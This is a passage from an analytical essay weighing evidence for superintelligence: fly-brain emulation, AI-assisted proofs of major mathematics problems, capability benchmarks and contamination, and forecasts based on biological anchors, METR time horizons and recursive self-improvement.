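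In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems, where Shiu is a senior scientist, connected this model to a simulated body. The virtual fly walked, rubbed its front legs together and drank from a bowl, and the company called it the first whole-brain emulation with a body to produce several behaviours, according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. The link between brain and body was the new part, but Eon did not release it at the time, as The Decoder pointed out. Without it, outsiders could not tell how much of the behaviour came from the fly's wiring and how much from the programmers.

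A better map followed in 2026, when Berg, Beckett and colleagues mapped a male fly's brain together with its nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. The nerve cord matters because it carries the signals that move the legs and wings. The map has 166,691 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. After the map's release in September 2026, hobbyists posted videos of virtual flies playing video games and trading cryptocurrency. Mineault examined how these worked and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. The virtual fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had learned a single song and made little use of its visual input. In other demonstrations, a separately trained program produced most of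 the behaviour.

The largest detailed map of a mouse's brain, published in 2025, covers one cubic millimetre of the visual cortex. It contains about 120,000 neurons, slightly fewer than a fly's whole brain, but 523 million synapses. That is over 4,000 synapses per neuron, compared with fewer than 400 in the fly, so mapping a mammal's brain is harder than the number of neurons suggests.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

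A wiring diagram shows how many synapses connect each pair of neurons, and often whether they excite or inhibit. According to Mineault, it omits how much current each synapse passes on, how long the signal takes, and how readily each neuron fires. Shiu's team used a few shared values in place of all these details. Their model still worked, which suggests that wiring alone determines much of what a fly does. But flies' brains are very similar to one another, and much of their behaviour is inborn. In a mammal's cortex, learning shapes far more of what the circuits do, so a model with shared values may work much less well.

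The images used to map the brain also show little of its chemistry. Hundreds of signalling chemicals change how neurons respond, sometimes throughout the brain. Most models leave these chemicals out, and most also omit the lasting changes in connections that allow an animal to learn. If an emulation of a person could not learn, it would have that person's knowledge but only part of their intelligence.

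Recordings from a living brain could supply some of the missing values, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. The recordings that come closest last minutes or hours and usually sample too slowly to catch individual pulses. Mapping destroys the brain, so researchers have to record first, and they have very rarely done both in the same animal. Many models may fit even good recordings, so Zanichelli and colleagues want experiments in which researchers switch particular neurons on or off and measure what the others do.

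Recording every neuron in a mammal's brain may remain impossible for a long time, because the equipment has to work inside living tissue without damaging it. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose to learn the rules that connect structure with function in worms, fish and flies, and apply them to maps of larger brains. This approach depends on the rules carrying over from one species to another. Nobody yet knows which biological details an emulation needs. If it must include the state of individual molecules, it could require vastly more resources.

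### The cost of emulating a mammal

Brain mapping is getting much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron fell from about $16,500 for the original roundworm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. In 2023 a report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that a complete map of a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for checking the traced neurons by hand. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, a co-author of the 2025 report, estimates that such a map could now take about five years and $100 million. Researchers can expand brain tissue to 20 times its size so that ordinary light microscopes can trace the neurons, label each neuron with its own colour, and leave most of the checking to AI.

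Schons's estimate comes to about $1.40 a neuron, one-seventieth of the lowest cost anyone has achieved on a whole brain. At $1.40 a neuron, mapping the human brain would cost about $120 billion. The images would take up at least two zettabytes (two billion terabytes) before compression.

Running the emulation looks easier. Zanichelli and colleagues allow 0.3 million to 4 million FLOP/s per neuron, or between 3 × 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for a human brain. The supercomputer Frontier already exceeds that. Memory and the links between chips are tighter constraints, but according to a summary of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, experimental data is a bigger bottleneck than hardware or algorithms. The summary also says faithful emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and bees, may be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars.

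Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, which is less time than Schons allows for the map alone. Schons expects a human brain emulation within the next few decades. The Allen Institute, one of whose scientists worked on the report, also says it is probably a few decades away. These estimates come from people who work in the field, where earlier enthusiasts were far too optimistic. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who led a project to simulate a rodent brain, said his team could build a detailed model of a human brain within ten years.

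## What the AI systems built so far show

Nobody has emulated a mammal's brain, but engineers have built machines that do intellectual work in other ways. If a machine does a task as well as people do, the task doesn't require a brain, and people can build something that does it. If the machine does it better than anyone ever has, the best human performance was not the limit for that task. This evidence doesn't depend on any theory of intelligence, but each success is evidence only about the tasks the machine can do.

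The earliest superhuman results came in games. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess by searching about 200 million positions a second and judging them by criteria its programmers had chosen. AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, learned partly from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules. After three days of playing against itself, it beat the 2016 version by 100 games to none. So, at least in Go, people can build a system that plays far better than they do without having examples of better play to train it on. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and AlphaGo Zero could only play Go.

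### The Navier–Stokes equations

A question that people have tried and failed to answer is a harder test. In 2026 AI systems answered several such questions in mathematics. One was about the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to fluids:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f any outside force. The left side of the main equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The condition ∇·u = 0 means that nothing can compress the fluid. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could settle whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can reach infinite speed at some point (a singularity, or blowup).

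Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had already found much of a route to a singularity, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains. They combined infinitely many layers of fluid motion, each well behaved on its own, into a cascade that blows up. The remaining difficulty was that the prize problem requires the outside force on the fluid to be smooth. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the sum of these forces may not be smooth.

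According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI began its effort on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems. It put about 10,000 AI agents, all running on an unreleased model, to work on Navier–Stokes. The agents exchanged almost five million messages and had a proof after 88 hours. Another model took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* describes a fluid that starts at rest and reaches unbounded speed in a finite time, although its total kinetic energy stays bounded.

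If all the agents worked throughout, they spent 880,000 hours on the problem, or 440 working years of 2,000 hours each. OpenAI put the cost at several million dollars, which is a few dollars per agent-hour. People chose the problem and organised the agents, and the proof relied heavily on the strategy of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two of them the heroes of the story.

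Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic may also deserve some of the credit. They had worked on closely related problems for about a year, partly with OpenAI's models. According to Live Science, Buckmaster's public statement appears to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents benefited from this work, which OpenAI denies. On 20 November the two released a stronger result of their own, also with heavy use of AI, in which the fluid blows up with no outside force. According to *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), they followed one of the routes that experts had expected to work. They computed an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it.

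### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Riemann hypothesis

People contributed less to the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture about 3-SAT. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI published its own refutation with a Lean proof. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). People could therefore understand and even improve the idea once they had seen it, although nobody had thought of it in 27 years.

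The Riemann hypothesis had been open since 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for suitable numbers s is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians can extend the function to nearly all complex numbers. Riemann conjectured that, apart from a well-understood set of exceptions, every number where the function equals zero has real part ½. If he was right, there is a limit to how irregularly the primes can be spread. For example, there are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the conjecture implies that the standard estimate of that number is off by no more than about a million.

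In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described an unreleased version of Claude that had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had improved a known result about how many of the zeros satisfy it. Alpöge then worked on the problem with Claude for about six weeks and released a proof on 20 November, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). By Alpöge's account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started the search in a simpler setting and then moved to another where he saw a chance to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

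It is hard to say how much of the achievement was Claude's. Claude was clearly not working alone, but Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* points out that Alpöge has not revealed his prompts or how much computing he used. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) thinks Alpöge's success came from both skill at directing AI and access to better models and more computing than other mathematicians have, in unknown proportions.

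The proof is correct, though its 17 million lines of Lean code are far too many for anyone to read. A file can pass Lean's checks and still prove the wrong statement or rely on an extra assumption, so volunteers looked for both problems. They put the standard statement of the hypothesis in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They also ran the proof through several checkers written by different people in different programming languages, since the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

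Understanding the argument is taking longer. Newspapers reported that Claude had also written a 250,000-page explanation, but Alpöge later said this was a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. Within five days, his colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the code to about 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since outlined the argument in 15 steps, as Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports. A central idea is to construct mathematical objects that are highly divisible but must also be small. In a simple case of this conflict, no positive whole number below a million can be a multiple of a million.

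Many mathematicians had expected a proof to require new theory, meaning new concepts that explain why a statement is true. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, James Maynard of Oxford says it is too early to tell how much of the proof is new theory and how much is skilful use of existing techniques. If it is mostly existing techniques, AI has surpassed people at finding proofs but perhaps not at inventing the concepts that proofs use. Alessandro Masullo has written a rival 900-page proof without AI. Mathematicians are still working through it, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. If it is correct, a person could prove the hypothesis without AI too.

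These successes came sooner than most experts expected. In July 2026 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to fill gaps with plausible-sounding padding. Lean prevents much of this by rejecting any step that doesn't follow.

However, famous proofs are a selected sample and are weak evidence of how often AI succeeds. In October OpenAI published a large batch of results from another unreleased model. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), and Retraction Watch reported solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. That is a remarkable rate for open problems, but the model made no reported progress on the rest.

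### Scientific and software work

Other tests compare AI with experts on work that experts can already do. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several of these answers looked wrong until the researchers found that the errors were in the human solutions. With only 50 problems, the model's true success rate on calculations of this kind could be from about 89% to nearly 100%. All the problems were well defined, so the test did not cover deciding what to calculate, which is a large part of a physicist's job.

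Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested something closer to that kind of judgement in *TasteVal*. For eight open-ended problems in AI research, either Claude Opus 5.5 or a human expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, and the same coding agent ran the experiments for both. This separates the choice of experiments from programming skill. Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem by any of the 24 experts. Beating the best attempt is a demanding standard, but eight problems are a small sample, and all of them came from the field that AI developers know best.

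METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software. It also found that on coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

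Many uses require a model to succeed more than half the time. In METR's original 2025 study, the tasks that models completed 80% of the time were roughly a fifth as long as those they completed half the time. If that ratio still holds, a model with a 27-hour horizon can complete tasks of five or six hours 80% of the time.

OpenAI's agents have been less impressive on work from the company's own staff. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October they completed without help 46% of the research tasks from staff that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

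So models succeed about half the time on METR's tasks that take a person a day or more, but on OpenAI's tasks they reach that rate at a length of a few hours. The difference probably has several causes. METR's tasks have to be self-contained so that anyone can attempt them, whereas work inside a company often depends on unwritten knowledge about its systems and about what a colleague really wants. A person who already has that knowledge also finishes faster, so the task counts as shorter. OpenAI's figures are probably a better guide to how much of an existing job AI can take over today, while METR's are a better guide to how well AI works when someone has written down everything it needs to know.

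### Consistency, vision, memory and physical skill

Google researchers designed *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) to find mistakes that people would not make. Its 544 questions are easy for people, and the researchers built them from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

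The fall looks worse than it is. A model that has a 97% chance of being right each time, independently, will be right five times in a row with probability

0.97^5 ≈ 0.86.

Occasional random mistakes could therefore produce a drop of this size, without any deep confusion about particular questions. But such mistakes matter in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. It can still succeed if it notices and corrects its errors. This is easier in a domain like Lean, where a program detects every invalid step, than in planning an event or managing a team.

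Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on the exam, and letting models reason for longer helped far less with images than with text. This may be because a model that misreads an image at the start bases the rest of its reasoning on that mistake.

Current models also learn little from experience once their training ends. They can use the text they are working on and write notes to read later, but the network normally stays the same until its developers retrain it. Henry Molaison, who could form almost no lasting memories after brain surgery, shows that this kind of weakness can coexist with high ability. He still scored above average on intelligence tests, but he needed care for the rest of his life. Notes are a better substitute for memory in a machine that reads thousands of words a second than in a person, but a skill such as judging a client's mood is hard to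 write down.

Machines have surpassed people at some physical skills. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich reported that their drone Swift, which learned mostly in simulation, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Robots have not had comparable success at handling many kinds of objects in unfamiliar places, partly because developers have no collection of touch and force data comparable to the text on the internet, and because soft or slippery objects are much harder to simulate than a flying drone.

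The systems' abilities are uneven even in mathematics. Buckmaster wrote that the first AI-generated proof Alpöge sent him was the most horrendous he had ever read, and he apologised for releasing a paper he described as "AI slop". Explaining a proof well requires knowing what will confuse a reader, and no program can check whether an explanation succeeds.

AI is strongest where a computer can check the answers, because developers can then let a model practise on enormous numbers of problems and reward it for each success. *Understanding AI* suggests that the intelligence needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not generalise far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, so models might solve the hardest problems in those fields and still struggle to plan a wedding. But METR finds that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, which counts against a sharp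 divide between the two kinds of work.

### Contaminated benchmarks

Landgrebe and Smith, who call AGI mathematically impossible, argue that much of the apparent progress comes from flawed tests. Their main complaint is contamination, where a test's questions or answers end up in a model's training data. The model can then recall an answer instead of working it out.

Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real programming problems from public software projects. Developers often reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set that people had checked, and the top systems reached nearly 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop using the smaller set. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model could not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that models from several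 companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions without searching for them, as Landgrebe and Smith report.

Tests that reject correct solutions make a model look worse than it is, while memorised solutions make it look better. The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because a model kept failing them. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. If none of those 82 could be solved fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish much between models that score nearly 80%.

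Landgrebe and Smith also cite SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark designed to resist contamination. Leading models scored about 23% on it when it came out, compared with over 70% for similar models on the older test. But they acknowledge that the new problems were deliberately longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the gap, and nobody knows how much.

Researchers have found similar problems with other tests of AI models. When they hid one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question, some commercial models could guess what it had been, which is hard to do without having seen the question before. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. This would raise the published score even if all the versions were equally good, because the highest of many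 noisy measurements is usually too high. Models used to judge other models' answers tend to favour longer answers and those with an authoritative tone.

Landgrebe and Smith conclude that the flaws weaken the evidence for general intelligence without providing evidence against it. They are right about scores on old public tests, but much of the best recent evidence does not come from such tests.

| Evidence | Could leaked answers explain it? |
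|---|---|
| High scores on old public benchmarks | Yes, in part |
| 49 of 50 unpublished physics calculations | Hardly, unless the solutions leaked privately |
| Success on a company's new research tasks | No, because nobody has done them yet |
| Efficient choice of experiments in *TasteVal* | Not easily, because the model has to respond to new results |
| Proof of an open problem | No, because no complete answer existed to leak |

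Of the proofs, the Navier–Stokes one comes closest to a case of contamination, since the dispute is over whether unpublished human work influenced OpenAI's agents. Even if it did, Buckmaster and Alpöge had not yet solved the prize problem, so the agents could have picked up at most part of a method. A model can also use published ideas that few people know or that nobody has combined. Jonathan Keating of Oxford found many familiar ideas in an earlier OpenAI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. But human mathematicians also often solve open problems by combining published ideas.

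### What the record settles about the premises

The AI systems built so far don't show whether the materialism premise is true, because a machine can match a mind's results whatever the mind is made of. How strongly they support the other premises varies by domain.

| Domain | Have people built a machine that matches skilled people? | Does it exceed the best people? |
|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Yes | Yes, by a wide margin |
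| Finding mathematical proofs | Yes | Yes, on some famous problems |
| Inventing new mathematical theory | Unclear | Unclear |
| Well-defined physics calculations | Yes | In speed and cost, and probably in accuracy |
| Self-contained software tasks | Yes, up to about a day's work | In some of them |
| Everyday questions about images | Mostly, with odd errors | No evidence of it |
| Learning a job over months | No | No |
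| General physical skill | No, though some narrow skills | Only in narrow skills |

A plain "yes" in the middle column means that the reproducibility and buildability premises are true for that kind of work. It also refutes any argument that no computer could ever do that work, however plausible the argument's premises. A "no" is weaker evidence against the two premises, because many of the successes in the table would have been failures two years earlier.

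The non-optimality premise is settled for games and for finding proofs. The Riemann hypothesis was open for 167 years until one mathematician and an AI system resolved it in about six weeks. It is less clear whether the AI had better ideas than the best mathematicians or just tried many more ideas much faster. For Navier–Stokes, the number of agents and their speed clearly mattered, since 10,000 agents did the equivalent of centuries of work in four days. This distinction matters if superintelligence is defined by the quality of a single mind, as Chalmers defines it, but not if intelligence is a matter of performance.

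None of these systems is superintelligent, because they outperform people at too few kinds of task. But a critic who accepts these results can no longer argue that human intelligence is at a general limit, and has to say which abilities are at their limit, as Narayanan and Kapoor do for forecasting and persuasion, and why those abilities differ from proving theorems.

### Whether AGI already exists

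Some researchers think that machines have already reached human-level general intelligence. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego made the case in a comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (February 2026). They argue that general intelligence means having enough breadth and depth of ability. In their view, it does not require perfection or mastery of every field, which no person has, or a humanlike way of thinking, which an intelligent alien might lack. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, and Chen and colleagues think that language models are intelligent by the same standard. In one of their examples, people who talked by text with both GPT-4.5 and a person took the model for the person 73% of the time.

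The conversation test is weak evidence on its own, since people are easy to fool and the test rewards imitation. The argument from breadth is stronger, because a single model can write a legal brief, fix a program, translate a poem and solve a physics problem, and few people can do even two of these well. Models have also improved much since the comment appeared.

Critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reply that performance across many familiar tasks can come from statistical approximation, which breaks down in unfamiliar cases. The proofs of 2026 make this harder to defend for mathematics, but the odd errors in *Humanity's First Exam* are the kind of failure he means. His criticism is most persuasive for work where one strange mistake can do serious harm and nobody checks the result.

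A different objection is that a high total score can hide a missing ability. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, sets out the scale on which GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing but none for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system that scored 90% but had no long-term memory would still have a form of amnesia. Fares Fourati's *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore proposed an average that penalises uneven abilities more heavily, which cut GPT-5's score to about 24%.

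The scale has critics on the other side too. It weights ten cognitive abilities equally, which is as arbitrary as any other weighting, and takes its list from theories of human intelligence. A machine that made up for poor memory by searching its notes quickly might do a job well and still score badly. Goldfeder and colleagues would reject the scale altogether, since they think people are not general either. The published scores are also from 2025, so they provide little information about the best current models.

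If AGI means a machine about as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks, whether current systems qualify depends mainly on how long the tasks are. The best models can do most kinds of written work that would take a typical person a few hours, and they often do it better. They are much less able than a person to learn a job over several months and stop repeating their early mistakes. Researchers could test this by giving a model and a new employee the same office job for six months, with the same instructions and corrections, and comparing how much each improves.

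## Which premises forecasts of superintelligence rest on

Forecasters have used several methods to estimate when machines will reach or pass human-level intelligence. Every method assumes some of the premises and expresses others as numbers, such as how much computing it takes to train a system or how fast software improves. We can test how much a forecast depends on one of these numbers by varying it across the range that informed people defend and seeing how much the estimated date changes.

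### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote an influential forecast, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. "TAI" is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it.

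The estimates came from biology. The lowest started from the computation a human brain does while growing up, about 10^24 FLOP. The highest was the computation all nervous systems did during evolution, about 10^41 FLOP. Most of the others were for training an artificial neural network about as powerful as a brain. Cotra divided her probability among these estimates and reserved 10% for the possibility that none of them would be enough.

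This method assumes materialism and reproducibility, and treats buildability as a question of cost. It does not need the non-optimality premise, because transformative AI need not be superintelligent. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025. These rates multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year, so it would take 43 years to get from the lowest anchor to the highest. At the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate, it would take 17 years.

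Cotra's median date was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. Her estimate of algorithmic progress has proved the least accurate. She expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects later estimates that range from 1.5 times a year for small models to ten times for the whole process of making a model, and uses three in its own calculation. At three times a year, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would have needed about 7 × 10^28 FLOP with the algorithms of 2020. At ten times a year, it would have needed 10^32. The first figure is well short of most of Cotra's middle estimates, while the second reaches some of them.

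Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a more basic objection in 2021. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs doesn't indicate how much the other needs. If he is right, correcting the growth rates would not make the method reliable.

### Extrapolating effective compute

A simpler method leaves out biology and extrapolates the growth of effective compute. On DeepMind's figures, effective compute grows about 11-fold a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3 for hardware, spending and algorithms). The table shows how long a millionfold increase would take under other assumptions.

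| Assumption | Growth per year | Years to a millionfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Spending stops growing | 4.5 times | 9.2 |
| All three trends continue | 11.25 times | 5.7 |
| Algorithms improve sixfold a year | 22.5 times | 4.4 |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 37.5 times | 3.8 |

The range is only about five years, because exponential growth makes up for a lower rate fairly quickly. Much more depends on what a millionfold increase in effective compute would achieve. It could produce superintelligence if capabilities grow in proportion to effective compute. But if each further step in capability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, the increase would yield six more steps, and nobody knows how many steps separate today's systems from superintelligence.

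Falling costs would matter even if the best systems stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the cost of running a given AI task falls at least fourfold a year. OpenAI's effort on the Navier–Stokes equations cost several million dollars. At that rate of decline, a similar effort would cost a few thousand dollars after five years.

### Time horizons and AI 2027

METR's time horizons measure what machines do, so forecasting from them doesn't require a theory of the brain. The forecaster has to assume only that the trend will continue and that the tasks resemble the work that matters. METR first estimated that horizons double every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about a later update, puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

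The table extends both rates from the 27-hour horizon that METR reported in November 2026.

| Length of task | Doublings needed | Date if horizons double every 3.5 months | Date if every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 2027 | 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 2028 | 2030 |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 11.5 | 2030 | 2033 |

The choice of target affects the forecast about as much as the doubling time does. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% adds another 2.3 doublings, or 8 to 16 months, if horizons at 80% are still a fifth as long as those at 50%.

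The trend may also depend on computing power. In a talk for the conference organiser AI Engineer, Joel Becker of METR asked what would happen if growth in computing power halved around 2028. If the logarithm of the horizon rises in proportion to the logarithm of computing power, each doubling of the horizon after that date would take twice as long. On the faster trend, the date for the working-year task would then move from 2028 to 2029.

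Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR's tasks. Of the 170 in the original set, 66 were single steps that took people 30 seconds or less, and only seven were complex research problems that took at least eight hours. The original trend for long tasks was therefore based on few examples, nearly all of them in software.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, calls METR's horizons the best benchmark to extrapolate, according to Transformer. The group used them in its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, to help estimate when an AI would program better than the best people. For each later step up to superintelligence, the group estimated how long people would need without AI, then divided that time by how much AI would speed up research at that stage. A step that would take people 20 years would take about ten months if AI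 made research 25 times faster, and four years if AI made research five times faster.

In December 2025 the group published a new model that put the full automation of programming three to five years later, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. A METR study of research at Anthropic in late 2026 suggested a larger speed-up, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, put it several months ahead of the original scenario. The group's assumptions about brains and minds had not changed.

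### The proportionality thesis

A forecast that goes beyond the human level needs an assumption about what happens when AI systems do the research. Chalmers calls his the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more able than the last, 50 generations multiply ability by

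1.1^50 ≈ 117.

In Chalmers's example, the first gain in intelligence is 10% and each later gain is half the one before, so the total gain levels off at about 21%. If every gain were 10%, the total would grow without limit. Between these two cases, the result depends heavily on how quickly the gains shrink.

| Each gain is smaller than the last by | Ability after 50 generations | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|
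| 0% | 117 times | None |
| 1% | 45 times | About 17,000 times |
| 5% | 6 times | 7 times |
| 50% | 1.21 times | 1.21 times |

Nobody could distinguish the two middle rows from the first few generations alone. The third gain would be 9.8% in one case and 9.0% in the other, and no existing test measures ability precisely enough to detect that difference.

Chalmers recognises that the thesis might fail because intelligence has an upper limit, returns diminish, or more intelligent systems are not better designers. He also points out that it only has to hold for one kind of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. On the 1% row that would be easy by most standards, but on the 5% row it would depend on whether a sevenfold gain counts as superintelligence.

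### Models of recursive self-improvement

Economists have turned the thesis into something they can try to measure. Recursive self-improvement means that AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, which then speeds up the research further. Genewein and colleagues describe three ways this could work. AI systems could write better code and chip designs, produce data from which the next systems learn, or divide work among specialists and reinvest what they save.

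Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek modelled such loops in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). They treat technologies as a network in which progress in one feeds progress in others, and ask whether all the loops together are strong enough to keep speeding up. Cunningham and colleagues build on this framework. In their simplest calibrated version, progress accelerates without any growth in staff or computing if

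r × e × c > 1.

Here r is the return to research, the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort. The factor c measures how strongly capability responds to efficiency, and e measures how strongly research effort responds to capability. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

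They set r at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set c at 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about seven points. The loop then sustains itself if each point makes AI research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive. From what engineers report about their own work, they estimate roughly 9%. The strength of the loop is therefore

1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.59.

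In Chalmers's terms, a 10% improvement leads to a further 5.9%, then 3.4%, and so on. In his halving series, each improvement is half the size of the one before, so the loop has a strength of 0.5.

The result depends heavily on r. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest of the collected estimates, while effort still triples, r is 2.1 and the loop has a strength of 1.2, enough to sustain itself. But effort may be growing faster than that, which would lower r. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues think e has been rising lately and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

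A strong loop might also weaken. If AI can improve only one of two algorithms that a system needs, the other soon takes up most of the computing. An algorithm already running at 50% of its maximum efficiency can only double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause "growth spurts". They also warn that AI could become much better at improving algorithms without improving as fast at most other work. Progress would then be explosive in one field without producing a superintelligence.

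Economic feedback loops could add to the effect. AI companies can spend their revenue on more chips. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds that standard models of research-driven growth generally show explosive growth once machines can replace workers and people can reinvest output in more machines. These loops are slower because they require new factories and power stations.

In these models, the room above human level determines where progress stops. Forethought's estimates, corrected for Anthropic's disclosure about training compute, leave room for about 15 orders of magnitude of improvement from software and chip designs, and about 20 if more chip factories are included. In 2025 Davidson and Houlden estimated a 60% chance that, once AI has automated AI research, software improvements would compress more than three years of progress into one, and a 20% chance that they would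 compress more than ten. They were more confident that progress would speed up than that it would stay fast for long.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but argues that there is no good reason to expect it to then grow explosively to many times that level. Most models of an explosion use hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising until the quantity becomes infinite at a definite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and found that it reached infinity in 2026, but population growth has since slowed.

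Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt:

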